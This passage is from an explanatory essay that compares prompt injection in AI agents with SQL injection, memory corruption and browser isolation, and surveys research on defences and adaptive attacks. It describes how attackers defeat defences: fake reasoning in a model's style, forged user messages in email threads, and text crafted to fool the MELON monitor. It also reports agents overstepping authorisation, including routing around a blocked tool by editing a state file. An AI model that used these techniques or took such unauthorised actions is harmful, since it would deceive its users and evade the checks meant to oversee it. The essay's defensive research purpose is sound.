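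Even security products have had SQL injection flaws. In July 2025 CISA added one in Fortinet's FortiWeb to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities, as Thrunt's *Fortinet FortiWeb SQL Injection Vulnerability* records. FortiWeb is a web application firewall, which companies buy partly to block SQL injection. A customer whose own database code was safe could have become vulnerable by adding this layer of defence.

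CISA's Secure by Design campaign, which began in 2023, tries to move responsibility for security from customers to manufacturers. It asks manufacturers to disclose flaws along with their root causes and to make senior executives answerable for customers' security. Between November 2023 and July 2024, the agency issued alerts about default passwords, SQL injection and several other avoidable weaknesses. To prevent SQL injection, CISA and the FBI want companies to give their programmers libraries that use the safe method by default, and to check new code for unsafe queries when it is submitted. These measures address the main difficulty, which is that programmers will sometimes forget to apply a fix themselves.

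The campaign's results so far are unimpressive. According to Help Net Security's *CISA review makes the case for eliminating vulnerability classes* (2026), the agency's August 2026 review found that 41.5% of the exploited flaws in its catalogue belonged to types that had been on MITRE's list nearly every year since 2019. The article notes that the review does not address why years of voluntary pledges have underdelivered. The figure might have been worse without the campaign, but the review does not provide a way to tell.

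### Memory corruption

Programs written in C and C++ can write past the end of the space they have reserved. Suppose a mail program reserves 64 bytes for a sender's name and then copies in whatever name arrives. C does not check the length, so a 200-byte name overwrites the memory that follows. That memory often includes a return address, which tells the processor where to continue after the current routine. In the classic attack, the name contains machine code, and some of its bytes replace the return address with the location of that code. When the routine finishes, the processor runs the attacker's code.

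Non-executable memory stops this version of the attack. The operating system marks areas of memory that hold data, and the processor will not run anything stored there. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* cites this feature and prepared statements as precedents for separating instructions from data in agents, but non-executable memory has a less encouraging history than prepared statements.

The attacker can no longer supply code but still controls the return address. Hovav Shacham's *The Geometry of Innocent Flesh on the Bone* (2007) showed how to exploit this through return-oriented programming. A large program contains many short runs of instructions that end by returning to a stored address. The attacker fills the overflowing space with a list of addresses, each leading to one of these fragments. One fragment loads a number, the next adds to it, and a later one calls the operating system.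 With enough fragments, the attacker can carry out any computation using only instructions already in the program.

Non-executable memory prevented injected code from running, as its designers intended, but it did not stop the attack because data still determined which existing code would run next. An agent can have the same problem. Even if it treats nothing in the supplier's email as an instruction, a value taken from the email may determine who receives a message or which file the software opens.

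The next defence, address randomisation, loads parts of a program at unpredictable locations, so an attacker does not know where the fragments are. The defence is probabilistic, and it was weak on older 32-bit machines. In 2004 Shacham and colleagues attacked an Apache web server whose memory layout had about 65,000 possible positions. Each wrong guess crashed one process, but the server started another with the same layout, and the attack succeeded after 216 seconds on average. Modern 64-bit machines have far too many possible positions to guess this way, so attackers usually look for a second flaw that leaks an address.

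Control-flow integrity restricts where a program can jump. The compiler works out the legitimate destinations of each jump and adds a check before it. Precise checks are difficult to apply to large programs, so early practical versions allowed many destinations that a given jump would never need. By 2014 researchers had built attacks using only jumps that these checks allowed. An attacker may not need an improper jump. If she can overwrite the variable that records whether a user is an administrator, the program will follow its normal path and give her the administrator's powers.

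These defences made attacks much harder, and an attacker may now need several flaws where one used to be enough. But the mail program could still write 200 bytes into a space for 64. Memory-safe languages prevent this. In Rust, which is used for the same kinds of low-level work as C, the program checks the length and stops before it writes past the end. The compiler also rejects ordinary code that would use memory after releasing it.

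Google started moving new Android code to memory-safe languages around 2019. The company's reports give these figures for vulnerabilities caused by memory errors:

| Year | Share of Android vulnerabilities | Number |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 76% | 223 |
| 2022 | 35% | 85 |
| 2024 | 24% | under 50 |
| 2025 | under 20% | not given |

The 2025 share comes from *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025), published in November, when Vander Stoep expected the figure to be close to final. The number of flaws matters too, because the share would also fall if researchers found more flaws of other kinds. Google's counts, repeated in The Hacker News (2025), fell by more than three quarters between 2019 and 2024.

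Google achieved this without rewriting Android. According to The Tech Tribune's *Android Moves to Rust; Cuts Memory Vulnerabilities by 68%*, the company made new Rust code work alongside the old C++ and relied on flaws in old code becoming rarer as engineers find and fix them. Most of the benefit came from no longer adding new flaws. This bears on the complaint that redesign is impractical for products already in use, since a company can keep its existing system running and apply the safer design to whatever it builds next.

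Vander Stoep also compares vulnerability rates in the two kinds of code. Google had found one potential memory vulnerability in Android's 5 million or so lines of Rust, or 0.2 per million lines, while the historical rate for Android's C and C++ is around 1,000 per million. One flaw is a tiny sample, and some of the Rust is too new for anyone to have examined it thoroughly. Still, by the usual statistics for rare events, a count of one is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.1 per million lines, which would be roughly 900 times lower than the rate for C and C++.

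The one Rust flaw was in code that reads AVIF images. About 4% of Android's Rust code is in blocks marked "unsafe", which permit operations the compiler cannot verify, and an error in one of these blocks allowed an overflow. Android's memory allocator surrounds large pieces of reserved memory with pages that no program may touch, so the overflow caused a crash instead of silently corrupting data. An attacker could not have exploited the flaw, and Google fixed it before any public release. The allocator, a layer of defence that applies a fixed rule, had caught a mistake in the redesigned part of the system.

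Vander Stoep argues that safer code also makes the remaining layers more effective, because attackers often combine several flaws to get past a defence. Address randomisation, for example, is much stronger when there is no second flaw that leaks an address. He thinks the older layers were essential but expensive, "while still providing insufficient assurance".

Changes written in Rust also spend about 25% less time in review than C++ changes, and Google has to withdraw medium and large ones about a quarter as often. Vander Stoep compares changes of similar size by overlapping groups of programmers, which makes the comparison reasonably fair. However, the programmers chose which jobs to do in Rust, and Google was assessing its own programme. Elsewhere the old code remains, and Help Net Security says replacing large C and C++ programs can take years. Memory errors still account for three of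 the ten most exploited weaknesses in MITRE's ranking.

### Browsers and site isolation

Browsers run code from untrusted websites. Their basic rule is that a page from one site must not read another site's data, so a page of football scores cannot read the bank statement in the next tab. Early browsers enforced this rule with checks inside the same program that interpreted the pages, so an attacker who found a flaw in the interpreting code could switch off the checks.

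When Google released Chrome in 2008, it handled pages in separate processes, each inside a sandbox that blocked access to the user's files. This protected the computer from a malicious page but did not fully protect one site from another, because a single process could hold content from several sites. For example, an advertisement embedded in a page shared a process with the page around it.

In January 2018 researchers disclosed Spectre, a weakness in processors that let code read other data in its own process. An attacker no longer needed a flaw in the browser, so fixing browser bugs could not protect sites that shared a process from each other. Google had been working for years on site isolation, which gives each site its own process, and that year turned it on for nearly all desktop Chrome users. An embedded advertisement from another site now runs in a different process from the page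 around it. A more privileged part of the browser holds the cookies and gives each process only those of its own site.

The sandbox had become part of the design. Engineers drew its boundary according to whose content was inside and assumed an attacker might control everything within it. A hostile page that takes over its process gets only its own site's data, which the attacker already had. This resembles the rule that a model's privileges should drop to those of the party whose text it reads.

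Google said site isolation used about 10% to 13% more memory. On Android phones, which had less memory, the company at first isolated only sites where users entered passwords, and only on phones with enough memory. Site isolation also does little against cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets malicious code into a trusted site's own pages, for instance through a comment form. The browser runs that code in the trusted site's process because the code came from that site. Cross-site scripting ranks first on MITRE's 2025 list of the most dangerous software weaknesses.

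### Do agents fit the pattern?

David C considers the comparison between prompt injection and SQL injection dangerous because it encourages developers to hope for a similar fix. Prepared statements prevent SQL injection by keeping instructions separate from data, but a model only predicts the next token and has no built-in division between the two. He concludes that prompt injection may never be "totally mitigated" as SQL injection can be, and that developers should reduce its likelihood and impact.

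This argument rests on how current models work, so it does not prove that no future model could keep the two apart, and David C says only "may". But a database cannot tell a programmer's words from a visitor's either, once the site's code has pasted them into one command. The prepared statement solved that problem by having the site's code send them separately, and agent developers can sometimes do the same. The split mail assistant's date field works much like the question mark in the query, since the supplier can put any date in it but cannot change what the software does next.

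The comparison with databases fails when the agent has to understand the stranger's text to be useful. A database can find a supplier without interpreting the name, but if the manager asks her assistant to do what the supplier's attachment requests, the attachment has to influence what the assistant does. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* therefore treats browsers as a closer precedent, since they load new code while a page is running and restrict what that code can do. This precedent is also incomplete, because a website's owner decides which scripts belong on a page and the browser can identify the address each one came from. An agent often finds its instructions during a task, mixed in with other text, and it is hard to establish who wrote them.

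An agent that operates a browser can undo the separation that site isolation provides. If the purchasing manager is logged in to her bank, the agent might read a hostile page in one tab and then make a payment in another. The two sites still run in separate processes, but the same model reads both, and the payment looks to the bank like an ordinary click from its customer.

In all three histories, layered defences gave useful but temporary protection. Escaping stopped many crude attacks, and address randomisation protected a great deal of C++ code that nobody was going to rewrite soon. The large and lasting reductions came from removing the dangerous ability, provided that people adopted the change. With SQL injection, adoption was slow. By David C's account, attacks peaked around 2010, six years after MySQL introduced the fix, and it took a decade of breaches to produce better defaults.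 He fears the same will happen with language models, as companies build them into most of their applications before dealing with injection.

The precedents cannot show whether people will accept agents that lose features for the sake of safety. A prepared statement returns the same bids to an honest supplier as the unsafe query did, and a Rust program can do anything its C++ predecessor did. But a mail assistant that can no longer send mail has lost part of what the manager wanted it for. Judging by the history of SQL injection, even an improvement with almost no drawbacks can take decades to spread, so one that removes features will probably meet more resistance.

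There is also much less data on agent security so far. Android's engineers could count memory flaws before and after they changed languages. For agents, Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that practitioners fear the attack far more than the few recorded cases would suggest. There might be few cases because current defences work, because attackers have easier targets, or because victims do not notice. Each explanation would justify a different amount of redesign, and it is impossible to tell which one is right from counts of old software flaws.

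## Can a model be made to separate instructions from data?

A prepared statement works because the database has a separate place for data. If a language model had one, the mail assistant could treat the supplier's white text as part of an email, never as a request, and the filters and restrictions around the assistant would matter much less. Researchers have tried to build such a model, first by training and then by changing the architecture.

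### Role labels

Chat software already labels text by source, using special tokens, which are symbols reserved for this purpose. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) lists four kinds of text: system messages from the developer, user messages, the model's own outputs, and tool outputs such as search results or emails.

The software can delete copies of these role tokens from an email, so a stranger cannot forge them. But a role token is just one more input to the model's calculation, so it doesn't enforce anything the way non-executable memory does. The model has only learned from examples how much weight to give the text that follows the token. According to *When Context Gets Root* (2026), companies deliberately train models to favour the higher roles, and ordinary chat logs reinforce the habit because the assistants in them nearly always obey system prompts. If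 a bug then puts a stranger's text under a trusted label, this training gives the text more influence.

### Measuring separation

Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions from Data?*, treat a model as a function *g* with two inputs, an instruction and some data. Its output is a probability distribution over possible answers. Take a task *s*, some data *d* and an extra instruction *x*, which they call a probe. The separation score compares the model's answers when the probe is in the data with its answers when the probe is in the instructions:

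sep(g) = E[ D( g(s, x + d), g(s + x, d) ) ]

D measures how different two distributions are, and E is the average over a chosen distribution of tasks, data and probes. A model that never followed instructions in its data would score high, while one that joined its two inputs would score zero because it would receive the same text either way.

Nobody can calculate this exactly, because there are far too many possible answers. Zverev and colleagues therefore use probes with a telltale answer. In one example, the task is to classify the sentiment of a text about a product launch, and the probe asks for the name for a group of crows. The word "murder" will almost certainly appear if the model obeys the probe, and almost certainly won't otherwise. The measured score is:

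separation = (probes obeyed in the instructions but not in the data) ÷ (probes obeyed in the instructions)

Suppose a model obeys 800 of 1,000 probes when they appear in the instructions, and still obeys 600 of those 800 when they appear in the data. Its utility score, the share of probes it obeys in the instructions, is 80%. Its separation, the share of those 800 that it doesn't obey in the data, is 200 ÷ 800, or 25%.

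Zverev and colleagues ran 9,160 such tests on nine models, whose separation ranged from 13% to 73%. The more capable model in a family often scored lower, perhaps because it could do both tasks at once. They then tried three remedies, with these averages for the seven models that were not from OpenAI:

| Remedy | Separation | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.5% | 67.8% |
| Better-worded prompts | 52.6% | 62.3% |
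| Automatically optimised prompts | 44.7% | 69.9% |
| Fine-tuning | 95.5% | 50.0% |

Fine-tuning (further training on selected examples) came close to solving the problem as measured, but the models also stopped following many instructions they should have followed. GPT-4 did better with a prompt telling it to obey only the marked task, which raised its separation from 21% to 95% and its utility from 83% to 97%, although GPT-4 had also helped to write the test material. The low scores without a remedy may be somewhat unfair, because the test put the data in the user's message, and models learn to obey users. But a question about crows is much easier to resist than a carefully designed attack.

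### From StruQ to ASIDE

*StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) is modelled on the prepared statement. The application supplies the instruction and the data separately, and a front end joins them with reserved delimiters after removing any imitations from the data. This blocks a strong attack in which an email contains a fake answer to the first request, to make that job look finished, and then a fake new request. *StruQ* also trains the model on examples whose data contains an extra instruction that the correct response ignores.

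With StruQ, hand-written attacks succeeded less than 2% of the time. GCG, an automated attack that uses the model's own gradients to choose an effective string of tokens, still succeeded 58% of the time against a Llama model, down from 97%. Chen and colleagues said that StruQ was not yet fully secure.

Wallace and colleagues, at OpenAI, extended the idea to several levels of privilege. They wanted the model to follow lower-level instructions that fit the higher-level ones and ignore those that don't. To teach it to follow instructions that fit, they split requests such as "write a 20 line poem in spanish" across levels and trained the model to answer as though it had received the whole request at once. To teach it to ignore the others, they trained it to answer as though it had never seen them. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, the training improved defence against attempts to extract the system message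 by 63%. It also improved resistance to jailbreaks, which try to defeat a model's safety training, by over 30%, even though it included no jailbreaks. However, the model also refused or ignored some harmless requests. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) extends the hierarchy to five levels, the number in OpenAI's 2025 specification for its models.

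*SecAlign* (2024) introduced training on pairs of responses, which teaches the model to prefer an answer to the user's request over an answer to an injected one. In the original tests, even GCG almost never worked. But *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) notes that the success rates for both StruQ and SecAlign were measured mainly with a single injected command, to print "Hacked!". *May I have your Attention?* (2025) then broke fine-tuned defences of this type with attacks designed around the model's architecture.

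*ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) changes the model's architecture. A model turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding, and the word "send" normally gets the same embedding whether it appears in the manager's question or the supplier's email. ASIDE rotates the embeddings of data tokens by 90 degrees, taking the numbers in pairs and turning each (a, b) into (−b, a). The application controls which tokens are rotated, and nothing written in an email can change that. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on ordinary instructions, with no attacks in the training data.

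ASIDE raised separation scores by 12 to 44 percentage points, mostly with little loss of utility. Average attack success fell from 14.7% to 4.9% on one test of injections in text, but only from 45% to 36% on another. ASIDE gives the model a label that attackers cannot forge, but the model still has to learn how to use it, because nothing in the architecture prevents an instruction such as "send the file" from leading to a tool call even when it is labelled as data.

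### When style outweighs the label

*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) examines why role labels fail. Many models write out their reasoning under its own role label before they answer, and they learn to act on its conclusions. The researchers put fake reasoning, written in the target model's style, into user messages to test whether the model would treat it as its own.

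They tested six OpenAI models, including three from the GPT-5 family, on 313 harmful requests. Without the fake reasoning, the models complied with at most 4% of the requests. With it, attacks succeeded 17% to 52% of the time against the GPT-5 models and more than 80% of the time against the other three. Absurd arguments, such as that the model could help make cocaine because the user was wearing a green shirt, worked about as well as plausible ones.

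The researchers then had another model rewrite each piece of fake reasoning, keeping the argument but removing the words and sentence patterns typical of the target. Average attack success fell from 61% to 10%. Neither the role label nor the argument had changed, so the style must have accounted for most of the effect.

To see how this happens inside a model, the researchers took passages of ordinary web text and wrapped each one in five different role labels in turn. They trained a simple classifier, or probe, to identify the label from the model's internal activity. Because the same passages appeared under every label, the probe could learn only the effect of the label. But when they applied it to real conversations, it also responded to style. On average, it gave genuine reasoning an 85% probability of being reasoning when the text was correctly labelled and 83% when it had no label. When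 they relabelled users' messages as tool output in four models, the probe still gave them a 76% to 88% probability of being user text.

In a further experiment with ordinary injections, the researchers hid the same file-stealing command in web pages with 212 different introductions, some of which stated that the user had written the command. They ranked 1,000 attempts by how strongly the command registered as user text. Attacks succeeded 2% of the time in the lowest-ranked group and 70% in the highest.

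These results suggest that a model infers who is speaking mainly from the text's style and gives the label little weight. Ye and colleagues conclude that current models resist attacks by memorising familiar patterns. The evidence is strongest for fake reasoning, where they changed the style and little else. With the hidden command, the introductions differed in many ways, so something besides the perceived role might explain part of the pattern. They also probed only models with 20 to 120 billion parameters, and larger ones may behave differently.

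### What the impossibility proofs assume

Several proofs from 2025 and 2026 show that certain defences cannot be perfect. In *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026) consider models in which trusted and untrusted text go through the same internal computation, which also produces decisions such as whether to call a tool. No mechanism beyond an outsider's control guarantees that the two kinds of text stay separate. They also assume that any message has a practically endless number of equivalent forms, including translations and versions with meaningless characters added, and that the model has learned to treat these alike only from a finite set of examples. They prove that, under these assumptions, no defence inside the model can guarantee the same decision for every form of a message.

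Part of the proof concerns guessing where a piece of text came from. If trusted and untrusted text are equally common, the lowest possible error rate is:

error = ½ × (1 − TV)

TV, the total variation distance, is 1 if the two kinds of text never produce the same internal representation and 0 if their representations have identical distributions. If TV is 0.9, even the best detector is wrong 5% of the time. The two kinds of text certainly overlap at the level of single words, since both use the same vocabulary. Pant and colleagues assume that they also overlap in the later layers, which take context into account.

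Their theorem rules out a guarantee, but it does not show that for every model, some wording will defeat it. The property they study also differs from resistance to injection, because a model that obeyed the white text however it was worded would satisfy it. They exempt architectures that enforce separation and give ASIDE as an early example, which seems generous because many attacks on it still succeed.

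Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Defense Trilemma* that a filter that rewrites prompts before the model receives them cannot at once give similar prompts similar rewrites, leave every safe prompt unchanged, and make every result strictly safe. The proof assumes a danger score that varies smoothly, a space of prompts without gaps, and at least one safe and one unsafe prompt. If prompts lie on a line from 0 to 1 and everything below 0.5 is safe, the filter leaves 0.49, 0.499, 0.4999 and so on unchanged, so it must also leave 0.5 unchanged, even though 0.5 is not strictly safe. A borderline prompt may do no damage, though, and proving that clearly unsafe prompts get through requires a further assumption about how steeply the danger rises. The theorem does not apply to filters that block prompts outright, or to changes in training or architecture.

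*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) covers filters that block harmful prompts. In its proof, an attacker hides a harmful request in a time-lock puzzle, which takes a set amount of computation to open. The model has time to solve the puzzle, but a filter that runs much faster cannot distinguish the resulting prompt from a harmless one. The proof assumes that such puzzles exist and that harmless prompts are varied enough to hide one among them. It also applies to models designed for the purpose, so it does not show that commercial models have this weakness. Still, it is a reason not to expect much from a small, fast filter in front of a far more powerful model.

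*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* conjectures that persistent attackers will always evade separation that depends on the model. None of these proofs establishes this broader claim, and the best support for it is the record of defences that attackers have broken.

### Instructions an agent should follow

A model that never obeyed anything in its data would fail at many ordinary jobs. *You Told Me to Do It* (2026) studies coding agents that work from README files, which tell programmers how to install and run software. *RAISED* (2026) describes a website that asks for a code sent to the user's inbox. An agent that ignored the request could not finish the task. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* notes that products also depend on agents following instructions in add-on skills and tool descriptions.

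Wallace and colleagues recognised the problem. They say a model should follow the instruction "Click here for the Philadelphia 76ers score" on a website if the user wants the score. But for training, they assumed the model should ignore every instruction it found while browsing or using tools. The separation score has the same limitation, because an agent can raise it by ignoring the manual.

*AgentWatcher* (2026), which describes a monitor for injections, tries to list the exceptions. An instruction is acceptable if the user's task requires it or if it comes from a source the user named. If the user asks the agent to read an email from Alice, the monitor should not treat any instruction in that email as an injection. The purchasing manager asked about an email from her supplier, so this rule, read literally, would allow the white text.

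Labelling the supplier's words as data is therefore not enough to determine what the assistant should do. Even if a model could always identify those words, the right action would still depend on how much authority the manager had given him, which she may not have specified.

### False statements

An attacker can also mislead an agent without giving it an instruction. The supplier's email might say that company policy already authorises the assistant to confirm new delivery terms. *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* (2026) points out that current defences look for instructions, so they miss false statements. Such statements don't always work. The paper cites an experiment in which comments claiming that code had already passed an audit did not significantly change the verdicts of eight code-review models.

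Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, wrote pairs of business emails that differed in one clause. One version falsely claimed that the user's assistant had permission to reply, while the other said only that an automated reply would be fine. Two classifiers from Meta could barely tell the versions apart. When the user asked only for a summary, a Llama model replied to 54% of the emails with the false claim and 50% of the others, so most of its mistakes had nothing to do with the claim.

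A version of the same model with SecAlign training did worse, replying to 88% and 85%. *Meta-SecAlign* (2025) describes the training recipe, which aims to limit changes unrelated to security. When Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian asked both models to report suspicious emails, the SecAlign version flagged 55% of planted commands and the original flagged 90%. Neither model obeyed any of them. The extra training may have taught the model to ignore commands without teaching it to notice them or to respect the limits of the user's request.

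They also built an automated attacker that could revise its emails after each failure. Against Claude Sonnet 4.6, it eventually succeeded in 96.7% of 150 scenarios, compared with 0.67% for the unrevised emails. The most common trick was to forge an earlier message from the user and quote it in the thread. The test favoured the attacker in one respect, because the assistant was instructed to send mail without asking for confirmation.

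Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also prove a theorem. Suppose an agent has made every check it can, and two situations still look identical. In one, the user approved sending a message, and in the other, an attacker forged the approval. If the agent sends the message with probability *p*, it carries out the attack with probability *p* and blocks the legitimate message with probability 1 − *p*. The two error rates add up to 1, so at least one is 50% or more. This holds for any decision-maker, including a human secretary. But the theorem does not imply that such a pair of situations always exists. If a company records approvals in a system that outsiders cannot alter, the agent can check there and tell the two situations apart.

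### What would count as success

Training has nevertheless made attacks much harder. In a separate agent test by Ye and colleagues, ordinary planted commands succeeded at most 2% of the time against every model except the smallest open one, where the rate was 26%. An attacker had to add fake reasoning to raise the rates to 56–70%.

Newer models also seem better at judging whether a request is authorised. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested agents on email threads that combined an authorised internal task with an unauthorised request to write to an outsider. GPT-5.2 wrote to the outsider in 65% of cases, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the user added that external messages needed approval, the rate fell to 12% for GPT-5.2 and to zero for the other two. Those threads contained no deliberate attack, so the zeros are better evidence that the models can avoid honest mistakes than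 that they can resist an attacker.

A low attack success rate on familiar commands doesn't show that a model separates instructions from data. Restyling a planted command, or claiming that the user wrote it, shouldn't change whether the model obeys it. Ye and colleagues suggest using their probes to check whether a defence has changed how a model represents roles or has only taught it more patterns to recognise. An attacker who knows the training method should do little better than one who doesn't. The model should also remain useful, follow the manual when the user wants it to, and report the white text when asked about suspicious mail. StruQ, SecAlign and ASIDE each fail at least one of these tests.

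A model that passed those tests could safely answer the manager's question about her delivery without a restricted date field, as long as the supplier was truthful about the date. If the manager told the model to do whatever the supplier's attachment asked, someone would still have to decide which requests to forbid.

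## Experiments that test the layers

A model that sometimes obeys the supplier's white text may still be safe to use if the layers around it catch its mistakes. In experiments, how often they do has ranged from almost always to almost never. Most of this variation comes from who chose the attacks. Layers that stop nearly every attack in a fixed collection often fail against an attacker who has studied them, though they can still do far better than a person who approves requests without paying attention.

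### Twelve defences and a persistent attacker

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked twelve published defences, ten against prompt injection and two against jailbreaks. The developers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. Adaptive attacks, which are designed or tuned with knowledge of the particular defence, succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

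All their attacks follow the same loop. The attacker tries some texts on the protected system, scores the results, keeps the most promising texts and revises them. In one version, the protected model's gradients guide the revisions. In another, a language model suggests new texts and is trained further on the scores. In a third, a language model mutates the best texts of each generation. The researchers also held an online competition in which more than 500 people wrote attacks by hand. For each defence they picked the method that seemed most likely to work, and they assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power.

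| Defence against injection | How it works | Success of automated adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the trusted text and tells the model to attend to it | over 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | over 95% |
| Meta-SecAlign | Trains the model to ignore injected commands | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Scan text with a separate detector | over 90% each |
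| PIGuard | Scans text with a separate detector | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the task twice and compares the tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the method |

Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching had let through as little as 1% of a benchmark's standard attacks, and Meta-SecAlign had let through 2%. StruQ, the training method modelled on prepared statements, failed in every case the researchers tried.

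The attack on MELON shows how knowing a defence helps an attacker. MELON runs the agent once as normal, then again with a different request, to summarise whatever the tools returned. If both runs make the same tool call, the call probably came from the tool results and not from the user, so MELON flags an injection. Given the details of the method, the search soon defeated it by adding a note that told any system only summarising the file to ignore the instructions above. The planted command then took effect only in the real run, so the comparison found no match.

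The texts that got past the detectors were often mundane. One that Protect AI's detector missed was a note saying that a new company policy required anyone who rescheduled a meeting to log the change by deleting a certain temporary file. A detector that blocked text like that would also block a good deal of ordinary office mail.

### Why the earlier tests had shown near zero

Many developers had tested their defences on fixed lists of attacks that worked on some earlier model. They had often trained or tuned the defence on similar examples, so a good score might mean only that it recognised familiar attacks. When they used an automated attack, it was usually a general-purpose one such as GCG, run with little compute and not adapted to the defence. Nasr and colleagues consider such tools slow and unreliable against language models, and people are still better at breaking defences. On one subset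 of scenarios, the researchers' own search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human competitors collectively succeeded every time.

A static rate is the share of ready-made texts that work, while an adaptive rate is closer to the share of scenarios in which the attacker eventually finds a text that works, however many failed first. An adaptive rate of 96% therefore means that an attacker who keeps revising will nearly always succeed, not that 96 of every 100 malicious emails would get through.

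The researchers gave themselves some advantages. Their search could read a detector's confidence score after each attempt, which a stranger emailing the purchasing manager could not do. They wanted to know whether anyone could break a defence at all, not how much effort it would take. They mostly attacked each defence on its own, but they report that combining several guardrails didn't stop them. They still see a place for detectors as a way to stop unsophisticated attacks using few resources.

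### How auto mode works

The best evidence for layers comes from Anthropic's August 2026 study of auto mode, the part of Claude Code that decides whether an action may run without the user's approval. Nicholas Carlini, who also worked on *The Attacker Moves Second*, contributed to the study.

A probe scans the results that tools return and adds warnings to suspicious ones. When the model proposes an action, the system applies fixed rules first. These allow read and search tools to run immediately. They also allow edits to files inside the project folder, because the user can review those later through version control. Everything else, including shell commands and web requests, goes to an action classifier.

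The classifier is itself a language model and works in two stages. The first stage outputs a single token, for block or allow, and has instructions to lean towards blocking. If it blocks, the second stage reasons about the action before deciding. Anthropic published early error rates from 10,000 ordinary tool calls, 52 real cases in which an agent had overreached, and 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out:

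| | Ordinary actions blocked | Overreaching actions missed | Data theft missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes about 95% of the false alarms, which makes the product bearable to use, but roughly triples the share of dangerous actions that get through. The 17% figure comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could be between about 9% and 30%.

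In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but treated something the user had said as permission. A user who asks the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't clearly agreed to let it overwrite a branch's history. Hard denials solve part of this problem by blocking data theft and a few other kinds of action even when the user appears to consent. Anyone who wants such an action has to leave auto mode or run the command by hand.

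Anthropic withholds tool results from the classifier, along with the model's own explanations, which might bias it towards approval. In the company's tests, adding both made the classifier worse at catching overreach. But without tool results, it can't determine where a detail came from. If the agent tries to cancel job "abc123" and the user never mentioned that number, the agent may have looked it up or made it up. By contrast, the checker in OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, reads shortened tool results and can run read-only queries, according to *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026). It can therefore look the job up, but an attacker's text can reach it too.

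After a block, the model receives the refusal and looks for another way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the system involves the user again. This limits how often a hijacked agent can retry.

### People and the classifier on the same commands

In the August study's trial, the 1,053 paid testers worked in a purpose-built coding environment. They refused 143 of the dangerous commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 (89%). The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, but auto mode's block rate stayed level.

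The counts also show that a person would have added little to the classifier. Auto mode missed 116 commands, and the testers refused 6 of them. If people and the classifier had made their mistakes independently, the testers would have refused about 16. Requiring approval from both would have raised the share of commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. Although a person and a model are very different checks, they tended to miss the same commands, which is the positive covariance that Littlewood and Strigini described.

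The testers had nothing of their own at stake, so they may have checked commands less carefully than a developer whose own disk could be wiped. But they knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful. Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a production database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. That comparison is weaker because users choose their own mode, perhaps to suit the job, and because a model graded the harm.

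Even Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions. However, the commands in the trial were not disguised as routine ones.

### When the request is vague

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode in April 2026 without any attacker and found that it missed most of what it should have stopped. Their benchmark, AmPermBench, contains 128 requests for routine work such as cancelling jobs, restarting services and clearing out old branches or files. Each request has a clear aim but leaves something open, such as exactly which items it covers. The agent took 253 actions that changed something, and the researchers checked each one against what the user had authorised.

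Auto mode let through 81% of the unauthorised actions, and 93% in tasks that involved clearing out old files. One cause was a rule that lets edits inside the project folder skip the classifier. This rule covered 93 of the 253 actions. When the usual command-line tool wasn't available, the agent often achieved the same effect by editing the file that recorded the system's state. Exempting project-folder edits violates Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of complete mediation, and a better classifier wouldn't catch them because it would never receive them.

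The classifier also did badly on the other 160 actions. It blocked 29.7% of the unauthorised ones and 31.9% of the authorised ones, so a block was almost no indication of whether one of these actions was authorised.

Ji and colleagues deliberately chose vague requests, and they point out that their 81% doesn't contradict the 17% that Anthropic measured on real work. Anthropic had warned in *Auto mode for Claude Code*, its launch announcement of March 2026, that the classifier might allow risky actions when the user's intent was ambiguous. When *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* repeated the tasks with newer versions of Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code, the agents still took 143 unauthorised actions, alongside 217 authorised ones.

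Outsiders find the classifier hard to study because Anthropic hasn't released its source. *Ajar* (2026) had to test it inside the product, where only actions that the agent proposed reached the classifier. The paper's experiments put the instructions to the agent in the system prompt. When the same instructions were in the user's message instead, auto mode allowed every action presented to it, presumably because a request from the user counts as permission. A user who pastes a stranger's text into her own message may therefore be giving that text the authority of her own request.

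### Attacks that Anthropic had not seen

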